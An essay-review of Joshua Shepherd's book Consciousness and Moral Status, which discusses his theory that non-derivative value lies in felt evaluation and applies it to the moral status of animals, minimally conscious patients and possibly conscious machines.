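# Joshua Shepherd's Consciousness and Moral Status and what it implies for machines

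## What the book asks and how it defines moral status

In *Consciousness and Moral Status*, a short book of moral philosophy that Routledge published in 2018 and made free to read, Joshua Shepherd asks what makes some conscious experiences worth having and others terrible. He also considers how the answer affects what people owe to animals, to patients with severe brain injuries and to machines that might one day be conscious. Ethicists had long written about pain and pleasure, but few had asked directly what consciousness contributes to the value of a life. Shepherd argues that the value of conscious experience partly explains a being's moral status, meaning whether and how much the being matters morally for its own sake.

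Shepherd is a philosopher of mind and action. According to his career note, *Joshua Shepherd*, he earned a doctorate at Florida State University and then held a fellowship at Oxford's Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics. The book, his first, dates from his time at Oxford. Since May 2023 he has been a research professor at the Universitat Autònoma de Barcelona.

Shepherd begins with a man called Billy, who is lying ill on a couch. It starts to rain, and Billy notices Mrs. Ruffles, an old golden retriever he is minding for a friend, whining at the window. He thinks that she is just a dog, feels terrible for thinking it, and still wonders whether he could stay put a little longer. Shepherd has no doubt that Billy should let her in, but he is interested in Billy's thought. Billy seems to suppose that the dog's misery counts for less than his own because of the kind of thing she is, and it is hard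 to say what would make that true, or even what it would mean.

Hedda, a mother of three, hits a tree while skiing in Italy. After several days in a coma she enters a minimally conscious state, a diagnosis for patients who show some signs of awareness, unlike those in a vegetative state. She makes unintelligible sounds when her family is in the room, and one of her nurses thinks she enjoys Johnny Cash. Her doctors expect little further recovery. Her family come to believe that she would not want to live like this, but she left no clear instructions, and they will probably have to go to court to have artificial nutrition and hydration withdrawn. They could probably have avoided this if the doctors had found her to be in a vegetative state, so her husband, who was at first happy with the diagnosis, comes to see it as a burden. Her nurse is glad of the diagnosis because he thinks she is conscious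 and that her consciousness deserves respect.

The last case is set in the future. Your granddaughter is an engineer whose laboratory has combined several narrow computer programs in a single robot. During tests of its powers of inference, the robot asks whether the staff intend to turn it off afterwards. It occurs to you that the robot might be conscious, and you wonder whether it would then be more than just a robot.

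The word "just" appears in the examples of the dog and the robot, and Shepherd also uses it of a lobster in a boiling pot. In each case, someone is ranking one mind below another or doubting that there is a mind at all. Shepherd thinks nobody can assess such rankings without some understanding of the kinds of value that different conscious minds contain.

The book has three parts. Part I defines consciousness, value and moral status. Part II, by far the longest, develops a theory of what Shepherd calls phenomenal value, the value present within conscious experience. Its central claim is that such value requires felt evaluation. Part III applies the theory to machines, animals and human patients in three brief chapters. Shepherd warns at the start that the book will offer "nothing like a moral algorithm", and he presents Part III only as an illustration of how the theory can help. He doubts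 that principles are of much use in actual cases and thinks it more useful to understand which values and reasons are involved. The book should therefore be judged on whether it directs the attention of Hedda's family to the right things, not on whether it tells them what to do.

### Consciousness and value

Shepherd's subject is phenomenal consciousness. A mental state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like for the subject to be in it. The *Oxford English Dictionary* lists six senses of "consciousness", and Shepherd sets aside most of the everyday ones, such as being awake or having a sense of oneself. He concedes that the phrase "something it is like" points to phenomenal consciousness more than it explains it. He points to it again by asking what a person regains on waking from dreamless sleep. His answer is a shifting field of experience that includes sights, noises,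 a song running through the head, worries about the day and perhaps a pain in the back.

In *Sentience and Moral Status*, the philosopher David Chalmers defines phenomenal consciousness more briefly, as subjective experience. He also warns that some writers use "sentience" for consciousness of any kind, and others only for the capacity to feel pleasure, pain and the like. A being could in principle be conscious without that capacity, since it might see and think without anything feeling good or bad to it. Much of the later argument about Shepherd's book concerns this difference.

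Shepherd is concerned with the value that things have whether or not anyone notices it. This differs from the value people place on things by liking, fearing, admiring or regretting them. When a friend sits unmoved through a great film, for example, we naturally think the friend has missed something that is there.

Some of this value is derivative, which Shepherd illustrates with fried okra. A decent fryer has value only because you need one to make good fried okra and have the experience of eating it. That experience has non-derivative value, meaning value that does not depend on being useful for, or connected to, something else of value.

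Shepherd uses the term "essential value" where many philosophers would say "intrinsic value", and he explains why in a footnote. A thing's intrinsic properties are, roughly, those that any perfect duplicate of it would share, wherever the duplicate was. Its essential properties are those that make it the thing it is. The choice between them usually matters little. On some theories of perception, though, the object a person perceives is part of the experience, so a person could not have the same experience of seeing a tree without that tree. The tree would then be essential to the experience, but it would be odd to call a tree in the garden intrinsic to it. Shepherd speaks of essential properties to avoid taking a side on those theories, though he says he is not sure much depends on the choice.

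Shepherd also allows that a thing may have non-derivative value because of its relations to other things. Christine Korsgaard's example is a beautiful painting, which has no value if it is locked in a closet forever but is good for its own sake when people can look at it. Shepherd reports this without endorsing all of it.

Shepherd insists that value is not all of one sort, to be added up and maximised. He quotes Marcia Baron's observation that we should produce as much as possible of some values, but honour others by not violating them.

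### The definition

The usual starting point is Mary Anne Warren's: to have moral status is to be an entity toward which moral agents have, or can have, obligations. That is too loose as it stands. If you hold some object sacred, I may be obliged not to desecrate it, but the obligation is to you and the object has no claim on me. So philosophers add that the entity must matter for its own sake, and this is also how the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* defines the term. A being that meets the condition is a moral patient. Shepherd puts the qualifier in his own way: an entity's moral status is a function of its nature, of the properties that make it what it is. He then gives his definition, which has two parts:

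- An entity has moral status if and only if it bears non-derivative value.
- The particular reasons we have to treat it in various ways are largely a function of the way it bears that value.

The first part determines which things have moral status. The second concerns what we owe them, and it is needed because Shepherd treats moral status as a placeholder, not as a further property that generates duties by itself. To say that Mrs. Ruffles has moral status is to say that there are reasons to treat her in certain ways because of what she is. We still have to work out what those reasons are and why they exist. These reasons can differ between beings without any difference in rank. David DeGrazia, whose work on animals Shepherd often draws on, points out that overriding an autonomous person's choices for their own good is a serious matter, while dragging his own dog to the vet is not.

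The word "largely" allows for other kinds of reasons. A being can be useful as well as valuable in itself, and Shepherd thinks its non-derivative value will generally outweigh its usefulness when the two conflict, though perhaps not if one person's death would save a billion others.

The clause about nature rules out moral status that comes from someone else's attachments. Billy has promised a friend to look after the dog, which gives him a reason to get up, but he owes that to the friend. The dog's moral status would be the same if nobody had ever cared for her, though philosophers who ground moral status in relationships disagree. The clause also narrows the first part of the definition, which is too broad on its own. If Korsgaard is right, the painting in her example has non-derivative value when it hangs where people can see it. By the first part alone, it would then have moral status,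 and would lose it on going back into the closet. The clause prevents this by requiring that status come from a thing's own nature.

Shepherd's theory in Part II is about the value of experiences, but he treats the subjects who have them as the moral patients. He explains in a footnote that talk of an experience bearing value is short for talk of a conscious subject bearing value by having it. This seems right, but his wording leaves unclear the status of an animal whose every experience so far has been painful. Its life contains plenty of disvalue and nothing good, and no one wants to conclude that it lacks moral status. The chapters on difficult cases suggest an answer, since there Shepherd speaks mostly of the value "available" to a being, or of its potential for valuable and disvaluable experience. On that reading, moral status depends on the capacity for such experience, which the animal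 still has.

Shepherd's definition leaves much open, mostly on purpose, including whether moral status comes in degrees or whether there is a threshold above which everyone has the same amount. Both options have problems, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out. If status rises with some capacity, such as intelligence, then more intelligent people have a stronger right not to be killed, which hardly anyone accepts. If there is a threshold, someone has to explain why differences above it don't count and why a small difference at the line matters so much. *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* points out that most of the properties philosophers propose come in degrees, so a theory has to justify both its choice of property and how much of it is enough. Shepherd says he has no settled view. He suggests that talk of "levels" belongs to extreme situations, where someone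 must choose which of two beings to kill, and he denies that slight differences in the value of their experience would justify choosing one over the other.

The definition also doesn't say that only conscious things have moral status. Shepherd thinks it arguable that rivers, ecosystems and important works of art have it. His definition is therefore more permissive than one DeGrazia offered in 2003, which requires that a being have interests and that our obligations rest at least partly on them. Shepherd's definition is also compatible with his argument five years after the book, in *Non-Human Moral Status* (Shepherd, 2023), that the judgement that consciousness is necessary for moral status is not secure enough to guide policy.

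### Healthy adults as the model case

Shepherd defines moral status this abstractly partly because he distrusts the more common approach. Most writers on moral status take healthy adult humans as the model case. Many add that such humans have full moral status, the highest level, which is usually taken to mean, among other things, that nobody may kill one of them merely to save several others. These writers then look for the feature that explains this status. Candidates have included self-consciousness, the capacity for intentional agency, the genetic basis for moral agency and the capacity to take part in the kind of relationship in which someone rears a person. They then ask whether infants, people with severe cognitive impairments or animals also have the feature, or can be connected to it in some way.

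Shepherd calls this assumption "pernicious", though he understands why starting from the case we know best seems modest. The search was supposed to explain why adult humans matter. Instead, philosophers justify the search by their conviction that adult humans matter most, and they treat any feature that fits this conviction as a discovery. Because adult humans have many features, philosophers have proposed many answers. Connecting the "marginal" cases to adult humans through one of these features is wasted effort if nobody has shown that the feature has any value in adult humans.

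In a later chapter, *The moral status of conscious subjects*, Shepherd distinguishes a members-first approach, which begins with judgements about who has moral status, from a value-first approach, which begins with what is valuable in the lives of the beings concerned and only then moves to status. He counts Peter Singer and DeGrazia as fellow value-first theorists, though he differs from them on specifics.

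He is right about how common the practice is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Disability and Moral Status* introduces "full" moral status as the status of cognitively nondisabled adult humans, and Chalmers defines it as mattering as much as ordinary humans do, and in the same way. Clarke and Savulescu (2021) follow the pattern almost step by step in *Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status*, the opening chapter of the volume that contains Shepherd's chapter. They are convinced that all ordinary adult humans have equal moral status, infer that some shared properties must explain this, and ask what those properties might be.

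But Clarke and Savulescu also give a reason for holding fixed the conviction that humans are equal. Slave-owning societies denied it, and their apologists had theories to justify the denial. Aristotle held that some people were natural slaves because they lacked the capacity for significant deliberation and foresight. A philosopher who derives everyone's status from an attractive account of what makes a mind valuable could reach a similar conclusion, unless human equality is used as a check on the account.

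This is a serious point, though it supports less than the members-first theorist needs. The history of slavery is a reason to insist that adult humans are equals, but not that they have higher status than every other animal, which is the part of the assumption Shepherd most wants to question. The point also bears on his own view, because if status varies with the richness of experience open to a being, and people differ in that, equality among humans needs some further defence. His later chapter proposes a practical notion of "full protection" for all beings above certain levels of richness. This would secure that equality in law and policy, though it looks more like a decision than a consequence of the theory.

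A defender could also separate the order of discovery from the order of explanation. Chalmers says his intuitions about moral status are often clearer than his intuitions about well-being, so he begins with status, while allowing that a being has status because its life can go well or badly for it. This is not circular, just as physicians could know that willow bark relieved pain before anyone knew why. The reply answers the charge that members-first reasoning runs backwards. It does less to show that clear intuitions about our own superiority are reliable, since we have a stake in the answer.

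Some philosophers do argue for their chosen feature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy largely supports Shepherd, saying that for most proposed grounds of moral status, the literature does not address why they should confer it, but it also describes exceptions. Kantians such as Korsgaard argue that anyone who rationally values anything must presuppose the value of their own rational capacities, and so of rational capacities in general. Contractualists derive moral status from an agreement that rational parties would make, which explains why the ability to make and keep agreements would matter. Utilitarians take morality to be about protecting and promoting interests, so whatever gives a being interests gives it a claim. These arguments may fail, but none of them begins by assuming that healthy adults are the model. Shepherd says only that "many" accounts begin that way, but his list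 of features that theorists have "seized on" includes those of Korsgaard and Jeremy Bentham, whose accounts do not.

Value-first theorists also have to start from intuitions. To work out which experiences are valuable, Shepherd later asks readers to judge imagined cases, much as his opponents do. His approach has a real advantage, because readers can judge whether an experience is good or bad for whoever has it without ranking species. But these readers are adult humans, and the experiences they can judge with any confidence are mostly their own.

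## Why felt experience carries value, and how much a mind can hold

Shepherd begins his theory of phenomenal value with a thought experiment from the philosopher Charles Siewert's *The Significance of Consciousness* (1998). You can either go on living the conscious life you expect to live or undergo a "phenol-ectomy", a procedure that permanently removes your capacity for conscious experience and changes nothing else. After the procedure, you would still make plans, judge that brie is better than cheddar, and have every practical benefit you expect consciousness to bring, but there would be nothing it was like to be you. Philosophers call such a being a zombie. Siewert says that if you would still rather stay conscious, you value consciousness for its own sake, because the two options differ in no other way.

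Shepherd thinks a fairly strong majority would choose to stay conscious rather than become zombies. In *The value of consciousness*, Neil Levy (2014) doubts that we can learn much from this. He argues that a great deal of what matters to us depends on what our mental states do and represent, and a zombie keeps all of that. His zombie twin responds to colour and timbre just as he does, so it has some kind of grasp of them. Siewert compares losing consciousness to moving into a black-and-white world, but a zombie still has colour vision and lacks only the felt experience of seeing colours. Levy finds it very hard to judge how great a loss that is.

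The blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2019) describes the rest of Levy's case. A zombie can have desires that are satisfied or frustrated. It can also have friends, health and an education, which some theories count as good for anyone who has them. Levy suggests that a zombie might even be happy. His evidence is "flow", a state of absorption in a demanding task in which people report great satisfaction but lose their sense of themselves. The blog points out that Levy may be confusing the loss of self-awareness with the loss of all experience. A climber absorbed in a rock face may have no thought of herself while still experiencing a great deal.

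Shepherd treats Levy's reply as a request for more theory. Siewert's choice suggests that people value something about consciousness, but not which features they value. The answer can't be just that there is something it is like to have an experience, since that is as true of agony as of delight. Some philosophers also hold that nobody can coherently conceive of a zombie. Shepherd therefore wants an account that doesn't rest on zombies, and he begins by asking readers to compare conscious experiences with each other.

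### Two claims about felt evaluation

His proposal is that value enters a mind with felt evaluation. An experience is evaluative if an appraisal of something is part of what the experience is like. It is affective if it involves pleasure, pain or emotion. Thinking that a beer is flat evaluates the beer, but the thought may come with no feeling at all, and then, on Shepherd's view, it has none of the value he is looking for. He makes two claims, each giving a necessary and sufficient condition:

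- The Affective-Evaluative Claim: a conscious experience contains some non-derivative value if and only if it has evaluative features to which feeling is essential.
- The Strong Evaluative Claim: a subject's mental life contains some non-derivative value if and only if it includes conscious episodes with such features.

"Value" has to include disvalue here, because agony is a clear example of a felt evaluation and Shepherd doesn't mean that there is something good in it.

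Shepherd tries to make claims that most theorists of emotion can accept. Christine Tappolet holds that fear is a kind of perception, which presents a dog, for example, as fearsome. Julien Deonna and Fabrice Teroni hold that fear is an attitude felt in the body as it prepares to ward the dog off. Shepherd's claims fit either theory, because in both, feeling is essential to the evaluation.

Shepherd tests the first claim on two examples. Koharu is an expert wine taster who used to love wine and now suffers from flat affect. She can still tell an exquisite wine from a poor one and describe it accurately, but she neither likes nor dislikes the taste. Saanvi, a tourist in London with a vague fondness for art, wanders into a dim room of Rothko paintings at the Tate Modern. She makes no judgements about them and doesn't wonder why they move her. She stares at a dark red rectangle and weeps. He concludes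 that Koharu's expert tasting has neither value nor disvalue as an experience, while Saanvi's experience is highly valuable, partly because it is so rich in feeling.

Koharu is the more useful of the two, because she can be compared with her earlier self. Her palate and judgement are intact and only the feeling has gone, so it is natural to attribute the loss of value to the loss of feeling. But she is one case, and the claim is meant to cover every kind of experience. Uriah Kriegel's *The Value of Consciousness to the One Who Has It* describes Willem van der Deijl's rival view that experiences of novelty and self-understanding improve a life by more than the enjoyment they bring. Shepherd has some room to reply, since he counts the emotions that accompany knowing and inquiring as affective. If interest is a feeling, many apparent counterexamples disappear, but the claim also becomes harder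 to test.

Kriegel raises a different objection in *The Value of Consciousness*. How an experience feels usually matches how it evaluates its object. Enjoying a beer, for example, feels good and evaluates the beer favourably. But yearning feels bad while evaluating its object favourably, and a lot of yearning seems to make a life worse. Kriegel concludes that an experience's value may come entirely from how it feels. Shepherd's claim, however, concerns only whether an experience has value or disvalue at all. The objection would be a serious problem if he had held that a favourable evaluation makes an experience good. He also discusses the yearning in nostalgia, which he suspects may be good partly because of how its painful side combines with the rest of the experience.

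### Sleeping Beauty and the argument from presence

The first claim is only about conscious experiences, so it leaves open whether mental states that nobody feels could have value too. Shepherd uses a story to show why this matters. In the near future, rich parents leave their children with robot childminders that are about as intelligent as adult humans. The robots sometimes ask not to be turned off for the evening, or to take the children further from home than the parents would like. Some parents feel severe guilt about recycling a robot with an outdated operating system, and they tend to be the ones who are convinced that the robots are conscious. If value doesn't depend on consciousness, these parents are worrying about the wrong thing. Any robot with a mind would presumably evaluate things already, whether or not it felt anything. Shepherd thinks consciousness is the right thing to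 worry about, and he supports the Strong Evaluative Claim with an argument about what he calls presence. Set out in steps, it runs roughly as follows:

1. There is something it is like for a conscious subject to be aware of things, and a mind without consciousness lacks this feature.
2. This feature is what makes an item present to the subject, or puts it before her mind.
3. Nothing outside conscious experience is present to a subject in this way.
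4. A mental state has non-derivative value only if it is present to its subject.
5. Among conscious states, only felt evaluations have such value, by the Affective-Evaluative Claim.
6. So a mental life contains non-derivative value only if it includes conscious felt evaluations.

Shepherd says he has looked for counterexamples to the third step and found none. That is unsurprising, because the second step already ties presence to there being something it is like. The fourth step is the one that needs support, which Shepherd draws from an example of Connie Rosati's.

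Rosati imagines a beautiful person, Beauty, who is alone in a world full of beauty and never wakes up. If good things occurring around Beauty were enough to make her life go well, we would have some reason to redecorate the rooms of permanently comatose patients and play music there. Rosati finds this dubious at best. She then supposes that Beauty wakes and notices everything but is indifferent to it, which doesn't seem good for her either. Shepherd's view accounts for both cases, since Beauty has no experiences while asleep and her indifferent waking experiences involve no felt evaluation.

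But a follower of Levy can explain both versions too. Philosophers distinguish phenomenal consciousness from access consciousness, which a state has when its information is available for reasoning, report and the control of action. A follower of Levy could say that good occurs in a life when the subject has access to something and responds to it favourably. Neither Beauty meets this condition, since the sleeping one has no access and the indifferent one doesn't respond. The two views would differ about a Beauty who is awake and seeks out sunsets, praises them and plans her days around them, all without feeling anything. Rosati doesn't discuss this case, and Levy and Shepherd disagree about whether such a life contains anything good, so step four assumes what Levy doubts.

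Levy (2024), in *Consciousness Ain't All That*, makes the same complaint about several other defences of phenomenal consciousness. In one, a prisoner wants his children to flourish and would be much better off if he were aware that they do. Levy replies that the prisoner lacks information rather than phenomenal consciousness.

Levy also suggests that real people may have unfelt feelings. People with prosopagnosia struggle to recognise familiar faces. They still have the emotional response that familiar faces produce, but they can't use it to identify the person. Levy infers that the response isn't conscious. These cases don't cleanly test Shepherd's claim, even though they involve real people rather than zombies, because if a person can't use the response, it isn't access conscious either. Anyone who thinks the response worthless could attribute that to the lack of access as easily as to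 the lack of feeling.

A defender of presence can still appeal to intuition. Kriegel imagines that God will turn you into a zombie tomorrow and then give you 900 years of riches and achievement. He expects you to be disappointed, and to be no happier if God lets you keep access consciousness, since a sufficiently well-organised system of beer cans could have that. Levy thinks such intuitions may be specific to a particular time. Homer's Greeks perhaps valued glory more than life, and might have accepted the offer for their own sakes. He also reports that, pain aside, his own experience seems rather thin, so he may be a poor judge of the matter. These doubts don't show that unfelt states have value, but they leave the Strong Evaluative Claim resting largely on an intuition that Levy isn't sure he shares. Shepherd's *Sentience, Vulcans, and zombies* (2024) restates the argument from presence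 without defending it.

### Experiences that do not fit the world

G.E. Moore, the Cambridge philosopher who wrote *Principia Ethica* (1903), would have agreed that the best things require experience. But he thought they were wholes that combine an experience with a worthy object, such as the enjoyment of something beautiful. He thought the emotion by itself had little or no value, and that the same emotion directed at something ugly could make the whole bad. If Moore was right, a theory of the value within consciousness explains very little of what makes the best things valuable.

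Shepherd answers with cases in which a person's experience doesn't match the facts. A traveller on business in France, whose family is in Finland, hears that a child has died and believes that it is their own. The traveller is mistaken but can't find this out for several days, and the grief is as extreme as if their own child had died. Those days will probably be among the worst of the traveller's life, and the traveller deserves our sympathy even though the grief rests on a false belief.

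To argue that good experiences have value, Shepherd adapts Robert Nozick's experience machine, which can give you any experiences you like. Nozick asked whether you would plug in for the rest of your life, and most people say no. Shepherd instead offers half-hour sessions. He would gladly take them, and he thinks most of his friends would too, however empty the contents. In *The Examined Life*, Nozick (1989) says that inner experiences matter, though other things do too, and that we would also refuse a machine that anaesthetised us. Kriegel asks you to choose between life in the experience machine and life outside it as a zombie, with no experiences. The second choice seems foolish to him.

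The grieving traveller makes the stronger case, but only about suffering. Someone could agree that misery is terrible whatever causes it and still hold that pleasure cut off from anything real is worth little. The part-time machine doesn't settle this, because people will spend a spare half hour on things of very modest value. Shepherd's briefer example of a relentlessly cheerful woman in a violent, corrupt and desperately poor city serves his purpose better. Her surroundings don't warrant her cheerfulness, yet it is hard to deny that she has a great many good days.

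Shepherd also answers an objection about misdirected emotion. He imagines a wicked man who delights in the struggles of the poor and feels deeply content with his life. Shepherd suggests that the man's delight revolts us partly because joy is so precious, much as people are revolted when someone desecrates a great work of art.

### Thick experiences and the hedonist's reply

If experiences have great value, it would help to know how to compare them. Jeremy Bentham measured the intensity and duration of a pleasure or pain. (He listed four other dimensions, but they concern how an action brings pleasure about.) Shepherd finds intensity and duration too crude. The day's first cigarette is a more intense experience than a Debussy étude, but the étude may still be better. Witnessing the birth of your child has a natural length, and prolonging it wouldn't necessarily improve it.

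Roger Crisp, a contemporary hedonist, does better by replacing the two measures with one. On his account, how good an experience is for you depends only on how enjoyable it is. Intensity can add to enjoyment, but so can wit or the experience's place in your life. Crisp imagines a woman who has just drunk a glass of cold lemonade and finished *Pride and Prejudice* for the first time. She may say that drinking lemonade, for however long, could never give her as much enjoyment as the novel did. Crisp can accept this without claiming that anyone could build an objective scale of enjoyment.

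Shepherd regards this as a clear improvement, but he doubts that one property covers everything that makes experiences good. His alternative is based on what he calls thick experiences, by analogy with thick concepts such as "courageous" and "rude", which describe and evaluate at once. A thick experience combines felt evaluation with descriptive content. For example, the experience of smelling the first coffee of the morning includes pleasure, the scent of those particular beans and a small thrill of anticipation. Shepherd holds that such an experience has its value because of everything that makes it the experience it is, including its descriptive features.

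Shepherd's main example is grief. Mourning includes terrible feelings, along with an awareness of who has died and what that person was in your life. If a neurological disorder gave you only the feelings, that would be bad, but Shepherd thinks it would be far less bad than grieving for someone you loved. So the awareness, which is the descriptive part of grief, must contribute to its disvalue.

A hedonist can reply that the descriptive parts of grief, such as knowing who has died, matter only because they make the feeling worse, and that the feeling is what's bad. Shepherd anticipates this reply and answers that it makes the descriptive parts irrelevant to the value itself, when they often seem to be just what the value requires. That fairly describes how grief seems, but his example doesn't rule out the hedonist's explanation. When we imagine the disorder in his example, we may be imagining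 a milder misery. To refute the hedonist, Shepherd would need two experiences that feel equally bad but differ in disvalue because of what they are about, and it isn't clear that anyone could recognise such a pair.

Shepherd's other examples have a similar weakness. Someone who tries betel nut, a stimulant, might find the feeling unpleasant and still value it for its novelty, but a hedonist can say that the novelty is itself enjoyable. Shepherd claims only that hedonism is incomplete, and allows that it gets a number of cases right.

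Another of Kriegel's hypothetical choices also challenges hedonism. God tells you that the rest of your life will be slightly more unpleasant than pleasant, with no torture and some joy, and offers to make you a zombie now. If only the balance of pleasant and unpleasant experience matters, you should accept. Kriegel would decline, and takes this to show that experience as such has value. Shepherd's theory allows a different explanation, since a mildly unpleasant life could still be full of thick experiences whose value doesn't follow from how pleasant they are.

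### Evaluative space

Without a single scale of pleasantness, Shepherd needs another way to compare experiences, and he starts with comparisons within one life. Suppose that near the end of your life you can upload your memories and skills into a virtual world, and you have to rank the kinds of experience your upload will have. Shepherd expects you to think about what matters to you. Your "evaluative space," as he calls it, covers all the ways you are disposed to evaluate things consciously, from a passing desire for a doughnut to your lasting attachment to a pet. Experiences of things with an important place in that space tend to be the best or the worst. He offers this as a way to think about differences in value, and admits that it doesn't explain what makes one experience more valuable than another.

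Comparing different kinds of mind is harder, and Shepherd calls his suggestions tentative. He describes an evaluative space by its size and its internal coherence. Size depends on the number, types and subtlety of a being's capacities for felt evaluation. Coherence depends on how well memory, reasoning and knowledge connect those capacities. Horses, for example, are good at recognising with one eye what they have learned with the other, while rabbits are bad at it, so what a rabbit learns about a danger on one side may not help it when the danger appears on the other. Shepherd thinks that greater size and, at least up to a point, greater coherence give a being more potential for valuable and disvaluable experience.

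Size alone already causes trouble for rankings. Shepherd compares three imaginary entities:

| Entity | Capacities for evaluation | Subtlety |
|---|---|---|
| A | Four: touch, vision, hearing, emotion | High |
| B | The same four | Low |
| X | Eight: the same four, plus smell and the sensing of temperature, electric fields and bodily damage | Low |

A's capacities make subtler distinctions than B's, and the two are otherwise alike, so A has the larger space. X has twice as many capacities as A, but each makes rougher distinctions, so neither of their spaces is larger on both measures. If X's capacities are no coarser than B's, X's space is also larger than B's. A and X then both rank above B, but neither ranks above the other. Ranking them would require deciding how much subtlety an extra capacity is worth, which Shepherd doesn't specify. Coherence is a further measure, and it could produce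 a different order. He also notes that a being with a fairly simple space might still have experiences with very high peaks and very deep valleys, so a small space needn't mean mild suffering.

The same thing happens with people. A composer can probably get more from a Debussy étude than a small child can, but the child may enjoy tag more than the composer enjoys squash. Shepherd concludes that direct comparisons between very different minds are rarely appropriate, just as it makes little sense to ask whether a painting contains more beauty than a song.

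Levy objects that this doesn't follow from there being many dimensions, because one mind can match or beat another on every measure, as A and B show. Shepherd hopes that advantages in one area will offset disadvantages elsewhere, but they won't if the dimensions rise and fall together. Levy thinks they may well do so, and Shepherd never argues otherwise. Someone who finds music richer at first hearing has more reason to study it, and studying it makes it richer still. People with money and free time can do this in many areas at once, so the value of people's experiences could end up rising with their social class. Levy adds that if the comparisons really are out of place, the theory can't justify putting human beings before mice.

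## Machines, animals and injured people

Shepherd spends only five pages on machines. He sets aside how societies that rely on machines should share their wealth and whether very intelligent machines would be dangerous, and he offers no test for machine consciousness. A machine might say that it was conscious, or work in ways that resemble a human mind, but we would need a theory of consciousness to know how close the resemblance has to be. There are many competing theories, most of them designed to explain adult humans. So he assumes that machines will some day exist that are at least potentially conscious, and asks how we should think about their moral status if they are. The engineers whose robot asks about being turned off couldn't use the chapter to find out whether it is conscious, but they could use it to decide what else they need to know.

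### Intelligence and felt evaluation

Most earlier thinking about the moral status of machines concentrated on how intelligent they might become. Shepherd distinguishes general intelligence from evaluative sophistication, meaning the size and coherence of a being's evaluative space. How much a machine has of each will depend on what people build it to do.

A whole-brain emulation is a program that copies the workings of a human brain. If one were conscious, Shepherd sees good reason to think it would have roughly the same potential for valuable experience as a human. He says any plans for using it would need rigorous public scrutiny. A machine that designs sturdy buildings would be less like us, but it might draw very fine distinctions between materials, sites and uses. He suggests it might have experiences of great value as it assessed a new site. He also imagines a machine whose only job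 is to take one person's problems and output the best decision. He denies that doing this brilliantly would give it a moral status like that of the person it advises. A machine can be very good at its work but have a tiny evaluative space. Even if such a machine is conscious, the value in its experience might be like that in a very simple animal's.

Shepherd quotes an extreme version of this possibility from Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom imagines a society full of complex structures, some far more intelligent than anything on the planet today, in which nothing is conscious or has a welfare that matters morally. He calls it "a Disneyland without children" because it produces economic miracles but has nobody to benefit from them. On Shepherd's view, even a society with conscious machines could come close to this if the machines felt very little.

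Shepherd has a tentative account of when evaluative sophistication would appear. He says pain is painful because we evolved to have goals that favour avoiding damage to our bodies. Whether a machine develops anything similar may depend on its goals and on how its design and surroundings require it to pursue them. Some very intelligent systems may reach their goals so simply that they never need to evaluate much.

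This account may explain why a machine would make fine-grained evaluations, but not why it would feel them. The building designer could be like Koharu, the wine taster who could still judge wine after losing her feeling for it. By Shepherd's own Affective-Evaluative Claim, the designer's expert judgements would then have no value as experiences.

Butlin and Lappas (2025), in *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research*, mention one way of closing this gap, which is that evaluative content may be what makes a conscious state feel good or bad. Agents tend to evaluate actions and states of affairs, so many conscious AI agents would then have feelings. Shepherd couldn't accept this without some further condition, because Koharu's judgements have evaluative content too. Chalmers is more doubtful that conscious AI systems will have feelings. He says AI developers have standard methods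 for building analogues of perception and thought, but none for affect. Some people suggest equating affect with the reward signal that trains a system, but few agree on this. He therefore thinks it a serious possibility that AI systems will be conscious before they can feel pleasure or pain. On Shepherd's view, the mental lives of such systems would contain nothing of non-derivative value, though Chalmers thinks the systems would still matter morally.

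Intelligence still plays a part in Shepherd's theory, since the coherence of an evaluative space depends on memory, reasoning and knowledge. In his later chapter, Shepherd compares a mind to a painter in a room. The painter's skill represents the capacities for felt evaluation, and the colours, brushes and canvases represent the rest of the mind. Better materials allow a painter to do more, but they produce nothing by themselves. Shepherd adds that, at least for practical purposes, his view could support views that tie moral status to cognitive sophistication. The chapter treats intelligence more favourably than the book does, but both allow that a highly intelligent mind could contain no value because nothing in it is felt.

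### Could there be beings above us?

Shepherd's main opponent in the chapter is Nicholas Agar, who argued in 2013 that beings with a higher moral status than ours are possible. Agar was responding to Allen Buchanan, who raised the difficulty that we can easily imagine beings more intelligent than we are, but it is hard to see how greater intelligence could put them in a higher moral category. Agar replies that if beings without our intellectual limits recognised a higher status, we ought to believe them, much as moderately talented students of mathematics defer to people whose skills are clearly superior.

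To show that they would recognise one, Agar relies on the view that adult humans have their moral status because of their capacity for practical reasoning, or reasoning about what to do. On this view, merely sentient animals have some moral status, and we have more because our practical reasoning is better. Agar thinks that practical reasoning, like mathematical skill and unlike knowledge of a language, can improve without limit, so beings who reasoned much better than we do would have a higher status still.

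Shepherd rejects most of this. If practical reasoning were enough for moral status, he says, the machine that outputs decisions would have a status similar to his own. He also questions Agar's assumption that humans rank above many other animals. His larger complaint is that the argument "fetishizes smarts", which have only derivative value, meaning that they are worth having for what they make possible. He thinks we should look instead at a being's evaluative space, which determines how much non-derivative value is available to it.

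Agar could reply that the decision machine solves somebody else's problems and has no ends of its own, so perhaps it isn't engaged in practical reasoning at all. This would save his premise from the counterexample, but a good part of a being's status would then depend on whether it has ends. Agar would have to explain why having ends matters if nothing feels good or bad to the being that has them. Shepherd also needs to defend his claim that intelligence is only derivatively valuable, because it assumes that Kantians are wrong to hold that rational capacities have value in their own right.

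Shepherd agrees with Agar that beings of higher status are possible, and he thinks some may already exist. Such beings would have larger or more coherent evaluative spaces, which would plausibly make much more valuable experiences available to them. This makes Buchanan's difficulty less severe, because we have some idea of what such an improvement would be like. A composer who once heard a Debussy étude the way a child does knows what a finer capacity for felt evaluation adds. Shepherd's uncomfortable conclusion is that future beings may have evaluative spaces so much more sophisticated than ours that, if only one group could survive, it would make sense to them and to us that the future beings should be the ones to live.

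### Choosing whom to kill

That conclusion is narrower than it sounds, because Shepherd speaks of "levels" of moral status only in extreme situations of this kind. Many people think that scientists may kill several mice for a valid experiment, but that killing a human is permissible only in extreme circumstances. One way to rank two beings is to imagine a situation in which it is permissible to kill one of them, make everything else as equal as possible, and ask which it should be. Shepherd thinks we should decide by the sophistication of each being's evaluative space, not by whether it is intelligent, rational or self-aware.

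But a forced choice requires a ranking, and we can't always rank subjects by their evaluative spaces, as the comparison of A and X showed. Machines may differ from us more than any animal does, so Shepherd's test might not give an answer in some of the cases he proposes it for.

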